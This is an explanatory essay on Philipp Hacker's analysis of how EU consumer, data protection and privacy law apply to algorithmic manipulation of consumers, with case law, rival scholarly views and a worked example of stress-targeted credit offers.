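# Philipp Hacker on algorithmic manipulation of consumers and EU law

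## The problem Hacker addresses and the laws involved

Algorithmic manipulation is the use of data analysis to find and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. In consumer markets, the manipulator is usually a seller, a lender or an advertising platform. The weakness may be a lasting trait, such as impatience, or a passing state, such as anxiety. Sax (2025), in *Manipulation*, links the concept's recent rise in law and philosophy to a common worry that digital environments are getting better at steering people without their noticing. No single EU statute covers the whole problem, so a case against a manipulative seller has to draw on consumer, data protection and privacy laws, which lawmakers wrote at different times and for different purposes.

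Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar who, according to Hacker's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), has held the chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder) since September 2020. Hacker submitted *Manipulation by algorithms* (2023) to the European Law Journal that same month. The journal accepted the article on 28 April 2021, put it online on 9 December 2021 and printed it in January 2023. When the journal accepted it, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries, and the AI Act were still Commission proposals, and the AI Act draft was a week old. Hacker therefore discusses the 2021 draft of the AI Act, not the 2024 regulation, whose Article 5 bans certain manipulative practices.

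People have always read one another's moods and used what they learned, but machine-learning systems now infer emotions and other mental states from images, voice or video. Hacker calls these systems mind-reading technologies and says firms increasingly use them in online transactions, in shops and even in public spaces. Advertisers hope to match people with products they are in the mood for, while privacy activists object to surveillance of the body and the mind. Hacker asks the narrower question of how far targeting cognitive traits or emotional states can manipulate consumers in a way that breaches EU market law.

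### General and targeted offers

Hacker identifies two ways a seller can exploit a mental state. One is a general offer, which the seller makes to everyone but designs to catch mostly people with a certain bias or emotion. Hacker's example is a contract with a low teaser rate followed by steep price increases. Heavily myopic consumers, who give too little weight to future costs, accept it, and most others do not.

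Suppose a credit card charges no interest for six months and 24 per cent a year afterwards. A customer who clears the balance within six months borrows for free, while one who means to clear it but carries 1,000 euros for another year pays roughly 240 euros in interest. The lender needs no information about either customer, because the vulnerable consumers identify themselves by signing. Economists call such a contract a screening device because the uninformed side writes terms that lead people to reveal which group they belong to.

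A lender making a targeted offer uses data to estimate which consumers are likely to be myopic and shows the card only to them. Data collection and algorithmic modelling increasingly make this possible. The card's terms may be the same as in a general offer, but a general offer also attracts some disciplined borrowers, whose free credit costs the lender money. By excluding them, the lender avoids that cost and still profits from myopic borrowers' mistakes. Targeting also changes the consumer's position, since nothing in the offer shows that other people received a different one.

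Hacker deals mainly with targeted offers. He adds that models may capture consumer weaknesses and optimise on them whether or not the firms using them intend it. A lender might train a model only to predict which customers will accept the card and bring in revenue. The result could be a list of myopic people, even if the lender never set out to find them.

### Two dimensions of manipulation

A seller who profits from a consumer's mistake has not necessarily manipulated anyone, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. Hacker takes two dimensions of manipulation from their debate and thinks both matter for the law. The consumer may be unaware of the influence or unable to choose rationally.

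Hacker's account of unawareness relies on Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who work on privacy and the ethics of technology. Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the target decides, and the target could not easily discover this even by trying. Hacker cites the philosophers Allen Wood and Robert Noggle for the impossibility of rational choice. On that kind of account, the manipulator gets around the target's capacity to deliberate and may do so openly, as with a guilt trip.

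Either of the two dimensions can be present without the other. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level influences people without their noticing, but they can still freely choose the cake. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative but allow that the benefit may justify it. They treat an open guilt trip as a failed attempt at manipulation, because a person who sees the influence can take it into account. A defender of the rational-choice view would answer that seeing the influence does not always enable a person to do so.

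This disagreement matters in practice because a duty to disclose does a good deal to help people who are unaware of the influence, but much less to help people who are desperate. If the lender had to print on its card offer, "Our model predicts that you will underestimate the later interest," the influence would no longer be hidden, and some people would throw the offer away. Yet a person in a panic about next week's rent might read the notice, understand it and still sign. Susser and colleagues themselves mention banks that might target financially desperate people with high-interest loans.

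Another difficulty is that Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so their definition fits badly when a model drifts towards vulnerable customers without anyone intending it. Klenk (2023), a philosopher at TU Delft, prefers an "indifference view" of manipulation to the "vulnerability view". Roughly, the indifferent manipulator wants influence that works and does not care whether it gives the other person good reasons. This is a fairly good description of a seller who optimises for sales and never looks at how they come about.

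### The tests of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The main EU law on unfair conduct by businesses towards consumers is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD. It covers a trader's conduct, including advertising, before, during and after a sale. Hacker centres the analysis on the UCPD and expected it to remain central even after the DSA and the AI Act. The Commission now proposes to repeal the directive and re-enact its substance in a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

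The directive relies on two concepts. A transactional decision is a consumer's decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay, keep a product or use a contractual right, including a decision to do nothing. Courts usually judge fairness by reference to the average consumer, a notional person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The European Parliament and Council add in recital 18 that this is not a statistical test, so judges must work out the typical reaction for themselves. Scholars dispute whether this standard suits data-driven markets.

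The tests run from specific to general, starting with Annex I, which blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Only these practices are unfair without a case-by-case assessment. The 2005 text has 31 entries, and later amendments added more. For instance, a trader may not falsely claim that an offer is about to expire, or tell a consumer that the trader's livelihood depends on the sale. A fake countdown on the credit card page would breach the first rule no matter who saw it. None of the original entries concerns the use of data about a consumer's weaknesses.

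Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every statement is correct. The deception must concern a listed matter, such as the price, and must be likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Article 7 applies the same causal test to traders who leave out, hide or obscure material information that the average consumer needs. A lender who buries the 24 per cent rate in small print probably breaches Article 7. If the rate is in plain view, the lender hides only the reason this person received the offer. Article 6 does list "the motives for the commercial practice and the nature of the sales process", so a lawyer could argue that it covers undisclosed targeting, but the text does not settle the question.

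Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, meaning harassment, coercion and undue influence that significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. The form relevant to algorithmic targeting is undue influence, which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the ability to make an informed decision. The factors in Article 9 include the timing of a practice and the exploitation of a misfortune that the trader is aware of and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A loan offer that arrives on the day a model infers distress comes close to undue influence. But a tempting advertisement does not obviously apply pressure, and if a firm's model found the pattern without the firm looking for it, the firm may not be "aware" of anyone's misfortune.

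What these rules miss may still fall under the general clause in Article 5(2), which has two conditions, both necessary:

- The practice is contrary to professional diligence, which is the special skill and care that one may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith.
- The practice materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour or is likely to. The trader must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision and thereby cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken.

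The second condition requires a comparison with what would have happened without the practice. That is hard to establish for a personalised offer, because the people the model selected were likely to accept anyway. The directive also allows ordinary salesmanship, since recital 6 protects incentives and brand-building that influence consumers without impairing informed decisions.

A court normally judges a practice by its likely effect on the behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. Under Article 5(2), if the trader directs the practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group instead. Article 5(3) covers practices that are likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group of particularly vulnerable consumers, in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. The court then considers the average member of that group, even if the offer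 went out to everybody.

The general teaser-rate card thus seems to fall under Article 5(3), and the targeted one under the group test in Article 5(2). But Article 5(3) names mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as the sources of vulnerability, and on an ordinary reading, myopia about money is none of these. Recital 19 is looser because it introduces the same list with "such as".

The directive is well suited to machine learning in one respect, because Article 11 lets a court or authority order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. The lender therefore cannot keep the campaign running on the grounds that it never looked for myopic customers. Article 3(9) also lets member states impose stricter rules on financial services, including credit cards.

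### Data protection and privacy law

Consumer law applies to the offer, whereas data protection law applies as soon as a firm collects and analyses the data behind it. In *The Perfect Match?*, Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna (2017) describe this as a contrast between fair contracting and fair processing. The main data protection statute is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2016.

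Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (Article 4(1)). This definition covers a prediction that a particular customer is myopic as well as the customer's address. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider revision of digital law. The Council of the European Union announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they want to keep the existing definition. Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

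Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance to predict their economic situation, preferences or behaviour. The lender's search for receptive customers is a clear example. The GDPR does not forbid profiling as such, but profiling needs a legal basis, like any other processing of personal data.

Article 6 lists six legal bases, of which three matter most to private firms. A firm may process data it needs to perform a contract with the person. Helberger and colleagues give the example of a weather app that uses a phone's location to show the local forecast. A firm may also rely on its legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or fundamental rights override them. Otherwise it will usually need consent, which Helberger and colleagues consider typically the only appropriate basis for sharing data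 with third parties for targeted marketing.

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 7 lets people withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. Helberger and colleagues cite a 2011 Dutch Supreme Court ruling as an example of national courts holding that disproportionate processing can be unlawful even with consent. Firms also generally may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for, so a bank cannot assume that it may search payment records for signs of poor self-control.

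Article 9 bans the processing of special categories of data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. These categories include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data that a firm processes to identify someone uniquely. Emotions are not on the list, so a system that registers boredom or irritation may fall outside Article 9 unless it also uses the voice or face to identify the person. A system that infers depression from a voice recording, however, probably produces health data.

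Article 22 protects people against decisions that a system makes entirely by automated means, for instance through profiling, if these have legal effects for them or affect them similarly significantly. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The standard example of a decision covered by Article 22 is the automatic refusal of a loan. It is much less clear that showing someone one advertisement instead of another affects them significantly enough.

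Privacy law overlaps with these areas of law but protects something different. Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 establishes a separate right to data protection. It requires that personal data, intimate or not, be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or another legitimate ground in law. The GDPR's wording reflects this distinction. Helberger and colleagues found "privacy" and "private life" only once each in the whole text, one of them in a footnote. They see protecting people against abuse of information asymmetry as an important aim of data protection law, and that aim is close to the concerns of consumer law.

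The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 applies the right to privacy to electronic communications. Under Article 5(3), a firm needs consent to store information on a user's device or read information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested or serves only to transmit a communication. The rule protects the device as part of the user's private sphere, so it applies even to a cookie that contains no personal data. It is often the first legal requirement a seller must meet to build profiles from browsing behaviour. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would add exceptions, which White lists as the provision of a service, audience measurement and the security of the device. The list does not include tracking people to target them with offers.

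## Hacker's view: consumer, data protection and privacy law must work together

Hacker argues that EU law in its present form struggles to deal with manipulation. He says consumer, data protection and privacy law must "complement and mutually support one another", with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) at the centre.

The case for combining the laws is strongest where a firm could satisfy each of them separately. To manipulate consumers with data, a firm must first find a weakness and then exploit it. The UCPD applies to the sales practice, and an honest offer with clear terms may comply regardless of how the seller chose its recipients. The GDPR governs how the seller chose them, but it has no test for whether the resulting contract is a bad bargain. The ePrivacy rules protect the customer's device and do not regulate the terms of the offer either. A firm could therefore obtain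 consent, make a truthful offer and still profit from a customer's panic.

Article 5 of the GDPR already requires processing to be fair. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, wrote in 2020 guidelines that fairness includes not exploiting people's needs or vulnerabilities. But the GDPR does not define fairness, and an authority applying the idea to a loan offer would need some standard of fair selling, which courts have been developing under consumer law for years. Those courts in turn have to decide what professional diligence requires of a trader who works with data, and the GDPR contains detailed rules on that.

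In a 2018 article on algorithmic discrimination, Hacker had already proposed combining the concepts of anti-discrimination law with the GDPR's enforcement tools, so that victims and authorities could find out what a model had done.

### An illustration: the stressed caller

The following example is an illustration, not Hacker's own. A customer phones an appliance shop because her washing machine has broken down. While she talks, software scores the stress in her voice. The shop sells a 600-euro machine on two instalment plans, one with 24 payments of 27.50 euros (660 euros in total) and one with 24 payments of 33 euros (792 euros). It tells callers with low stress scores about both plans, but tells callers with high scores only about the more expensive one, stating its price and interest rate correctly. The customer's score is high, so she hears about only that plan, accepts it and pays 132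 euros more than she would have on the other.

Firms already use what people say to voice assistants for advertising. Fassiaux (2023), in *Preserving Consumer Autonomy through European Union Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an audit of Amazon's Echo speakers, which found that Amazon and third parties tracked users' interactions with the speakers and that at least Amazon inferred users' interests from them. About 70 per cent of the third parties did not mention Amazon or its assistant in their privacy policies. Inferring an interest in shoes is very different from measuring stress, but both let firms use voice data to target offers.

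Under the UCPD, the customer's lawyer would probably start with undue influence, which requires pressure from a position of power. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about contracts that consumers had to sign while a courier waited, the Court of Justice required pressure that actively conditions the consumer's will. The shop sets no deadline and makes no threat, so the lawyer would have to argue that knowing about the caller's stress gives the shop power, and that making the offer at that moment applies pressure. Knowingly exploiting a grave misfortune also counts against a trader under the directive, but the software measures only the voice and can't show whether the caller is about to lose her home or just dislikes phone calls.

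The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive is more favourable to her. It suggests that a lender may be exercising undue influence if it targets people it knows have payment problems in order to exploit their situation. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a voice score is much weaker evidence of payment problems than a record of unpaid debts.

A breach of professional diligence looks easier to argue, because a careful trader would hardly withhold the cheaper plan from the people least able to look for it. The argument is stronger if the shop also analysed the voice unlawfully, since under the same guidance data protection breaches are relevant to unfairness, though not decisive.

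The lawyer must still show that the practice was likely to change the customer's decision. Suppose the shop ran a test in which half of the stressed callers heard the more expensive offer immediately and the other half received it by email the next day. If 30 per cent of the first group accepted and only 12 per cent of the second, the test would be good evidence that the timing affected customers' decisions, but only the shop has the results.

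The GDPR analysis starts earlier, with whether the shop has a legal basis for scoring the caller's voice at all. The shop does not need a stress score to sell a washing machine, so it cannot rely on the contract. Its legitimate interest in selling more expensive credit is unlikely to outweigh her interests, because a caller does not expect the shop to measure her stress. The shop would therefore need her consent, and a recorded message that calls "may be monitored for quality purposes" would not be specific enough to obtain it.

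Suppose instead that the shop asks permission to analyse her voice "to suggest a suitable payment plan", and she agrees. The wording hides what the shop does with the score, so her consent is not informed, and the request may also be a misleading practice under the UCPD. To get informed consent, the shop would have to explain that callers who sound stressed hear only about the more expensive plan, and few people would agree to that. So the GDPR's consent rule protects people well against this kind of targeting if authorities enforce it.

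Fassiaux reports a 2020 study in which only 11.8 per cent of websites using the five leading consent tools met minimal GDPR requirements. The French data protection authority later fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Fassiaux argues that manipulation can begin with the consent banner, since a firm uses the data it obtains there for later targeting.

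Whether the score counts as sensitive data depends on what it reveals. In a 2022 case about published declarations of interests (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation fall under Article 9. By the same reasoning, a score that points to an anxiety disorder would be health data, and the shop would normally need explicit consent. A score that shows only momentary stress is harder to classify, because most people who feel stressed are not ill.

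It is also uncertain whether Article 22 applies. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it, and a stress score that selects the payment plan may well count too. But the decision must also affect the customer significantly. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the national data protection authorities wrote that targeted advertising often does not have such an effect, but that it may when someone in financial difficulty regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. One call that costs 132 euros is a weaker case. In *Der personalisiert angebahnte (unerwünschte) Vertrag*, a German doctoral thesis on unwanted contracts that result from personalised marketing, Kaden (2026) treats the application of Article 22 to such marketing as disputed.

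The two laws are more useful to her together. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, including the score, which she could use as evidence that the shop targeted her. She could then seek a remedy under Article 11a of the UCPD, added in 2019, which gives consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. If the shop had recorded her voice through an app on her phone, the ePrivacy rule on access to devices might also apply. But nothing in the call gives her a reason to suspect something and ask for her data.

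### What Hacker proposes

Hacker says the last part of the article makes "three concrete proposals to update EU law." He does not describe them in the abstract or introduction, and Fassiaux, who cites the article among works on concerns about AI and consumer autonomy, does not report them. Only their general direction is clear from the abstract, where Hacker calls for "more broadly applicable measures" to supplement the drafts of the DSA and the AI Act. He thought those drafts filled important gaps, but mainly through specific provisions on platform transparency and on AI systems that affect consumers outside commercial practices.

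The appliance shop shows why broad legal coverage might matter. It sells its own goods by telephone and is not an online platform, so the DSA's rules on manipulative interfaces and targeted advertising do not apply to it. A law that covered only platforms would not help the shop's customer.

Kaden attributes to Hacker a more specific model of liability for exploiting limited rationality. It requires a substantial influence on the consumer, a considerable deficit in the consumer's rationality, and exploitation of that deficit, which is the breach of duty. The appliance shop might well be liable under such a rule. But Kaden discusses the model under damages in existing German private law, while the article's three proposals are meant to update EU law, so there is no good reason to equate the model with the proposals.

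Kaden also examines how hard it is to prove a deficit in rationality. Stress in a voice is at best indirect evidence of such a deficit, and many calm people choose bad loans. Kaden proposes requiring the seller to grant a contractual right of withdrawal. This would help the stressed caller, who could reconsider the next morning, but it would be less help to someone whose myopia lasts.

### How this differs from *The Perfect Match?*

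Hacker cites Helberger and colleagues for a similarly integrated view of EU market law. They reject a strict division that leaves everything involving data to data protection law, and want consumer law to apply in parallel. They mainly ask what consumer law can add, and much of their answer concerns information and remedies.

One of their examples is a smart watch whose buyer cares deeply about privacy. If the seller does not mention that it shares the data with third parties, it may breach the GDPR and commit an unfair commercial practice, because the buyer would have chosen differently. Another is a smart television that records viewing habits without proper notice. Data protection law may make the recording unlawful, but it takes contract and consumer law to settle whether the buyer can return the set.

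Helberger and colleagues argued in 2017 that if consumers largely oppose price discrimination, a trader should assume they want to know about it. Lawmakers have since moved some way in this direction. Terryn and Martos Marquez report in *AI and Consumer Protection* that traders must now disclose when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making. Critics consider this duty too narrow because traders need not explain how they adjusted the price for a particular consumer.

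Helberger and colleagues do not expect much from information alone. They say, with what they call only slight exaggeration, that consumers do not read it, do not understand it if they read it, and do not act on it if they understand it. This matters even more for Hacker's problem, which includes people who cannot choose rationally whatever a notice tells them. An integrated approach to manipulation therefore has to restrict how sellers may use consumers' weaknesses, as well as require them to disclose that use.

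### Later judgments of the Court of Justice

Since the article appeared, the Court of Justice has made it much easier to combine these laws in practice. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022), it allowed consumer associations to challenge data protection breaches through actions based on unfair commercial practices or unfair contract terms. The associations need no mandate from an affected person, so one could sue the appliance shop even if no caller noticed the software. Terryn and Martos Marquez welcome the ruling and consider it artificial to separate consumer, data protection and competition law in digital markets.

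*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, began as a competition case. The German competition authority had objected that Facebook combined its users' data with data from other websites and apps, and that people could refuse only by giving up Facebook. The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR while examining an abuse of dominance, provided it cooperates with the data protection authorities.

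Its reading of the GDPR is also relevant to manipulation. A firm can rely on its contract with a user only for processing that is objectively indispensable to that contract, so it is not enough that personalised content is useful to the user. Meta also could not justify personalised advertising by its legitimate interests, because users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect such processing without their consent. A dominant firm can still obtain valid consent, but users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without losing the service. The firm may have to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

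In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a rival sued under unfair competition law because the seller had not obtained customers' consent to process their health data. The Court held in October 2024 that the GDPR allows national law to give competitors such a claim. It also found that an order for a non-prescription medicine reveals health data, even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer. This makes it harder for a firm to argue that its inferences about health are too uncertain for Article 9. A rival appliance shop would have a motive to sue and would know the trade well enough to recognise what the software does.

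These judgments support Hacker on enforcement, but none decides whether exploiting an emotional state is unfair. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) counts at least seven EU laws that address dark patterns (interfaces designed to mislead or pressure users) and finds that none defines manipulation. A claimant who combines several of these laws must still show a court where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Trzaskowski similarly argues in *Manipulation by design* that the term "dark pattern" helps to identify problematic designs but does not draw the line between lawful persuasion and unlawful manipulation.

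Combining the GDPR and the UCPD may also leave in place a weakness they share, their heavy reliance on consent and autonomy. Durovic and Lech, who likewise want to blend consumer, data protection and competition law, criticise the Commission's earlier consumer reforms for continuing to rely on both.

### The pending reform of the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus could weaken the data protection side of Hacker's scheme. The Commission's narrower definition of personal data could affect a software supplier that receives voice clips and cannot identify the speakers, but it would matter little for the appliance shop, which knows the caller's name and address. The change is uncertain because the member states want to keep the existing definition.

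Two other parts of the Commission's 2025 proposal are more relevant. One would state that developing and operating AI systems can be a legitimate interest, subject to the usual balancing against people's rights. The shop could cite this when training its voice model, but would still have to justify using the score to sell more expensive credit. The other would allow a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An automated credit check may be necessary for the shop's contract, but knowing whether the caller is upset is not.

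Both changes would give the shop more arguments under the GDPR without making its treatment of the stressed caller lawful, so her case would depend more on the UCPD.

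## Rival views and the dispute over the average consumer

Scholars who share Hacker's worry disagree about how much of the problem the UCPD already covers. Some think courts need only interpret it properly, while others think its basic concepts do not fit digital markets. Another proposal would make the test depend on how concentrated the online advertising market is.

### Reading the directive broadly

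Esposito and Ferreira, in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the directive already prohibits "hyper-engaging dark patterns". They mean interfaces that use data analytics and known behavioural traits to keep people on a service longer, for instance through infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. On their account, anticipating a reward drives people more than the reward itself, so unpredictable rewards keep them checking. Algorithms then adjust the content to each user's earlier reactions.

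Scrolling is not a purchase, so the practice must first pass the transactional decision test. The Court of Justice has held that the concept includes decisions directly related to a purchase, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive extends it to decisions to continue using a service. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends writing this broad reading into the directive because the guidance does not bind courts.

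Esposito and Ferreira disagree with Hacker and classify these designs as undue influence. As they report it, his view is that manipulation is a form of deception and lacks the pressure that undue influence requires, because "one cannot be pressured without noticing it". They find this convincing at first glance, but reply that social scientists often use "pressure" for any manipulative practice. They add that a person can notice pressure without noticing how it works, as when a shopper reads "only two left" and does not realise that scarcity makes things look more attractive. The DSA also now protects users' free and informed decisions in words similar to those of the older directive, so Esposito and Ferreira think courts should interpret that directive in the same spirit.

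The scarcity message can count as pressure because the shopper sees it. The stressed caller in the appliance shop example hears a polite voice describing one payment plan and doesn't notice the steering. A court could treat that call as undue influence only if it counted any hidden steering as pressure, and it would then be hard to say which sales techniques don't apply pressure. Hacker's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "pressure".

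They also disagree with scholars who require the trader to know of the consumer's situation and exploit it, a position they discuss with reference to Hacker. Their claim that nothing in the directive's wording concerns the trader's mental state goes too far, since Article 9(c) refers to a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". Their better argument is that Article 9 lists factors for a court to weigh, and that the Court of Justice has decided cases on aggressive practices without examining what the trader knew or intended. On that view, a firm whose model gradually starts targeting distressed customers could be liable even if the firm neither knew nor intended this.

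If the argument from undue influence fails, Esposito and Ferreira fall back on the general clause, which does not require pressure. They argue that a trader who undermines users' autonomy does not act with professional diligence.

The 2021 guidance helps their side in another way. It treats vulnerability as dynamic and situational, so someone who normally handles money well may be vulnerable in the week after losing a job. It also suggests that a court may assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it targeted. A court that followed the guidance could deal with many targeted offers without any change to the directive.

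### Digital vulnerability

In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Helberger, Sax and colleagues argue that interpretation is not enough. The directive treats the vulnerable consumer as an exception to the average one. They want to reverse this for digital markets, where they regard vulnerability as universal.

They distinguish dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which has materialised, and do not claim that everyone is equally vulnerable all the time. Anyone on whom a firm holds a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which kinds of influence work on that person, is dispositionally vulnerable. The unfairness begins when the firm targets that vulnerability to distort the person's behaviour.

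This vulnerability comes largely from outside the consumer. Firms control the interface and can change it at any time, they learn more about consumers the longer the relationship lasts, and people have too little privacy to stop them. In the game Pokémon Go, for example, players hatch virtual eggs by walking and can pay for extra "incubators" to hatch them in. The developer can change which creatures come out of the eggs, see how this affects incubator sales, and then announce a limited-time event with a bulk discount. This can work on players who are not old, ill or credulous.

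Like Hacker, Helberger and colleagues want to connect consumer law with the GDPR. They suggest, for example, that a trader's duty to assess data protection risks should inform what professional diligence requires. They disagree with Hacker about Article 5(3), the rule on vulnerable groups. They cite his article as an attempt to stretch the existing definition to cover digital vulnerability. They would rather lawmakers revise the directive openly, because extending an exception to everyone upsets the directive's design.

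They also want the revised law to avoid the word "manipulation", which they say requires intent by definition. They write that it took nearly a century to free the control of commercial practices from questions of fault. Klenk's indifference view does not require intent, but a legal test based on effects would still be easier to apply than one based on either intent or indifference.

The usual objection to universal vulnerability is that a category containing everybody no longer identifies those who need the most help. Helberger and colleagues reply that people can share a disposition to vulnerability and still face very different levels of risk. This reply is sound in theory, but courts must still decide which uses of a profile are exploitative, and the concept alone is not enough to decide that. The proposed additions to the directive's blacklist are more useful here. One would ban using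 psychographic profiles to exert emotional or psychological pressure in order to sell products, and another would ban using personal data that the trader knows, or must know, was obtained unlawfully.

### The burden of proof

Under any test, someone has to show that a practice fails it, and the evidence is usually on the trader's servers. In *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a study for BEUC, Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues (2021) therefore propose presuming that data exploitation strategies are unfair, unless the trader rebuts this with an impact assessment or an auditor's certificate.

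The study argues that courts could derive this reversal from the existing directive, but concedes that nothing in the Court of Justice's case law suggests the Court is ready to impose it on member states. Esposito and Ferreira welcome the idea but believe the case law currently rules it out. Article 12 lets courts and authorities require a trader to substantiate factual claims, such as a claim that a product improves health, but this does not help the stressed caller, because the shop made no false claim.

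BEUC asks lawmakers to make businesses prove that they complied with the law once a consumer presents indications of an unfair practice. If a court or authority in the same member state had already found the practice illegal in a final decision, the business could no longer dispute that it was unfair. In claims for compensation, courts would also presume that the practice caused the harm.

BEUC's proposal seems justified for targeted offers, where the trader can easily obtain evidence that the consumer cannot, but it needs to define more precisely what counts as an indication. If the stressed caller learned that a neighbour had heard about both payment plans on the same day, that should probably be enough, and the shop would have to produce its call records and explain the difference. A bad bargain alone should not be enough, because every dissatisfied customer could then force a firm to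 open its systems.

In their 2021 study, Helberger and colleagues cite a draft of Hacker's article for the idea that professional diligence could require precautionary audits, but they point to the PIP breast implant scandal as a warning about private certification. They also dispute the draft's position that a firm buying targeting tools from others is responsible only if it controlled the breach or should have known about it. They argue that the directive does not require fault, so a shop that rents its voice software is responsible for the results.

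### Market power

In *Neutralizing Online Behavioural Advertising*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt look beyond the seller to the intermediaries that decide which advertisements people see. Research has linked extroversion in investors with paying higher prices for financial assets and buying more of them when they are overpriced. The University of Oxford (2021), when presenting the research, gave the example that an advertiser could therefore wait until it believes someone is in an extroverted state of mind and then show them an offer to invest.

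An advertisement that exploits a person's inferred weaknesses may do little harm if the person also sees advertisements that do not. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt call the latter "non-personalised outside options" and worry that a powerful intermediary can make them much less visible. They propose that courts apply a stricter average consumer test where the market for intermediaries is highly concentrated. Under that test, reducing the visibility of outside options could be misleading or aggressive. They prefer case-by-case assessment to a ban on behavioural advertising.

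They cite Hacker's draft as an example of a holistic approach to data protection, competition and consumer law. Their own article focuses on the link between consumer and competition law. Some critics argue that the economic reasoning of those two fields conflicts with the individual rights central to data protection law. A proposal that relies mainly on the UCPD avoids much of that dispute.

Market power explains why a consumer may be unable to escape manipulative advertising, but it is a less convincing explanation of why targeting is unfair. The appliance shop has many competitors and uses no advertising intermediary, yet it exploits its caller when she is unlikely to shop around. Competition may not protect her, since rival shops could install the same software. Laux and colleagues themselves expect that more competition between intermediaries would probably shift the problem from analysing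 data to acquiring it. Concentration is better treated as a factor that makes unfair targeting worse than as a condition for finding it unfair.

### The average consumer and individual weaknesses

All these positions face the same difficulty. The directive's test is how a hypothetical typical person would react, but a targeted offer works because the recipient is atypical in some respect.

Suppose a seller has five versions of an advertisement, each using a different appeal, such as scarcity or guilt, and a model chooses the version that should work best on each person. Shown to people at random, the scarcity version raises the share who buy from 4 to 5 per cent. Among the people the model selects for it, the share rises from 4 to 9 per cent. A court will see a mild sales technique if it considers the message's effect on the general public, but one that more than doubles sales if it considers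 the average member of the selected group.

The group test in Article 5(2) allows the second approach, and Laux and colleagues build on it. They argue that if a firm selects people for a particular irrationality, it is not circular to assume that the average member of the group will behave as irrationally as the firm predicted. This is a good answer for groups, but it is weaker where every consumer receives a different combination of messages. In those cases, a court would need something like the guidance's single-person perspective.

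Averages can also hide effects on a minority of people. Esposito and Ferreira cite a review of research on social media and adolescents' mental health, in which studies of individual differences found negative effects on wellbeing for about 10 to 15 per cent of adolescents, positive effects for a similar share, and little or no effect for most. Esposito and Ferreira admit that nobody has settled how a court should turn such findings into a judgment about the average user.

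#### The *Compass Banca* judgment

On 14 November 2024 the Court of Justice decided a case that directly raised the behavioural objection. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, had offered customers optional insurance together with personal loans, although the insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority found that the presentation led many customers to believe the two contracts came as a single package. It attributed this to framing, the effect that the way a choice is presented has on the decision. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority rejected. In 2019 the authority classified the practice as aggressive and fined the bank 4.7 million euros.

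The bank appealed, and the Italian Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer standard should reflect bounded rationality, the finding that people make decisions with limited attention and predictable errors. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) report in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that no national court had asked this before.

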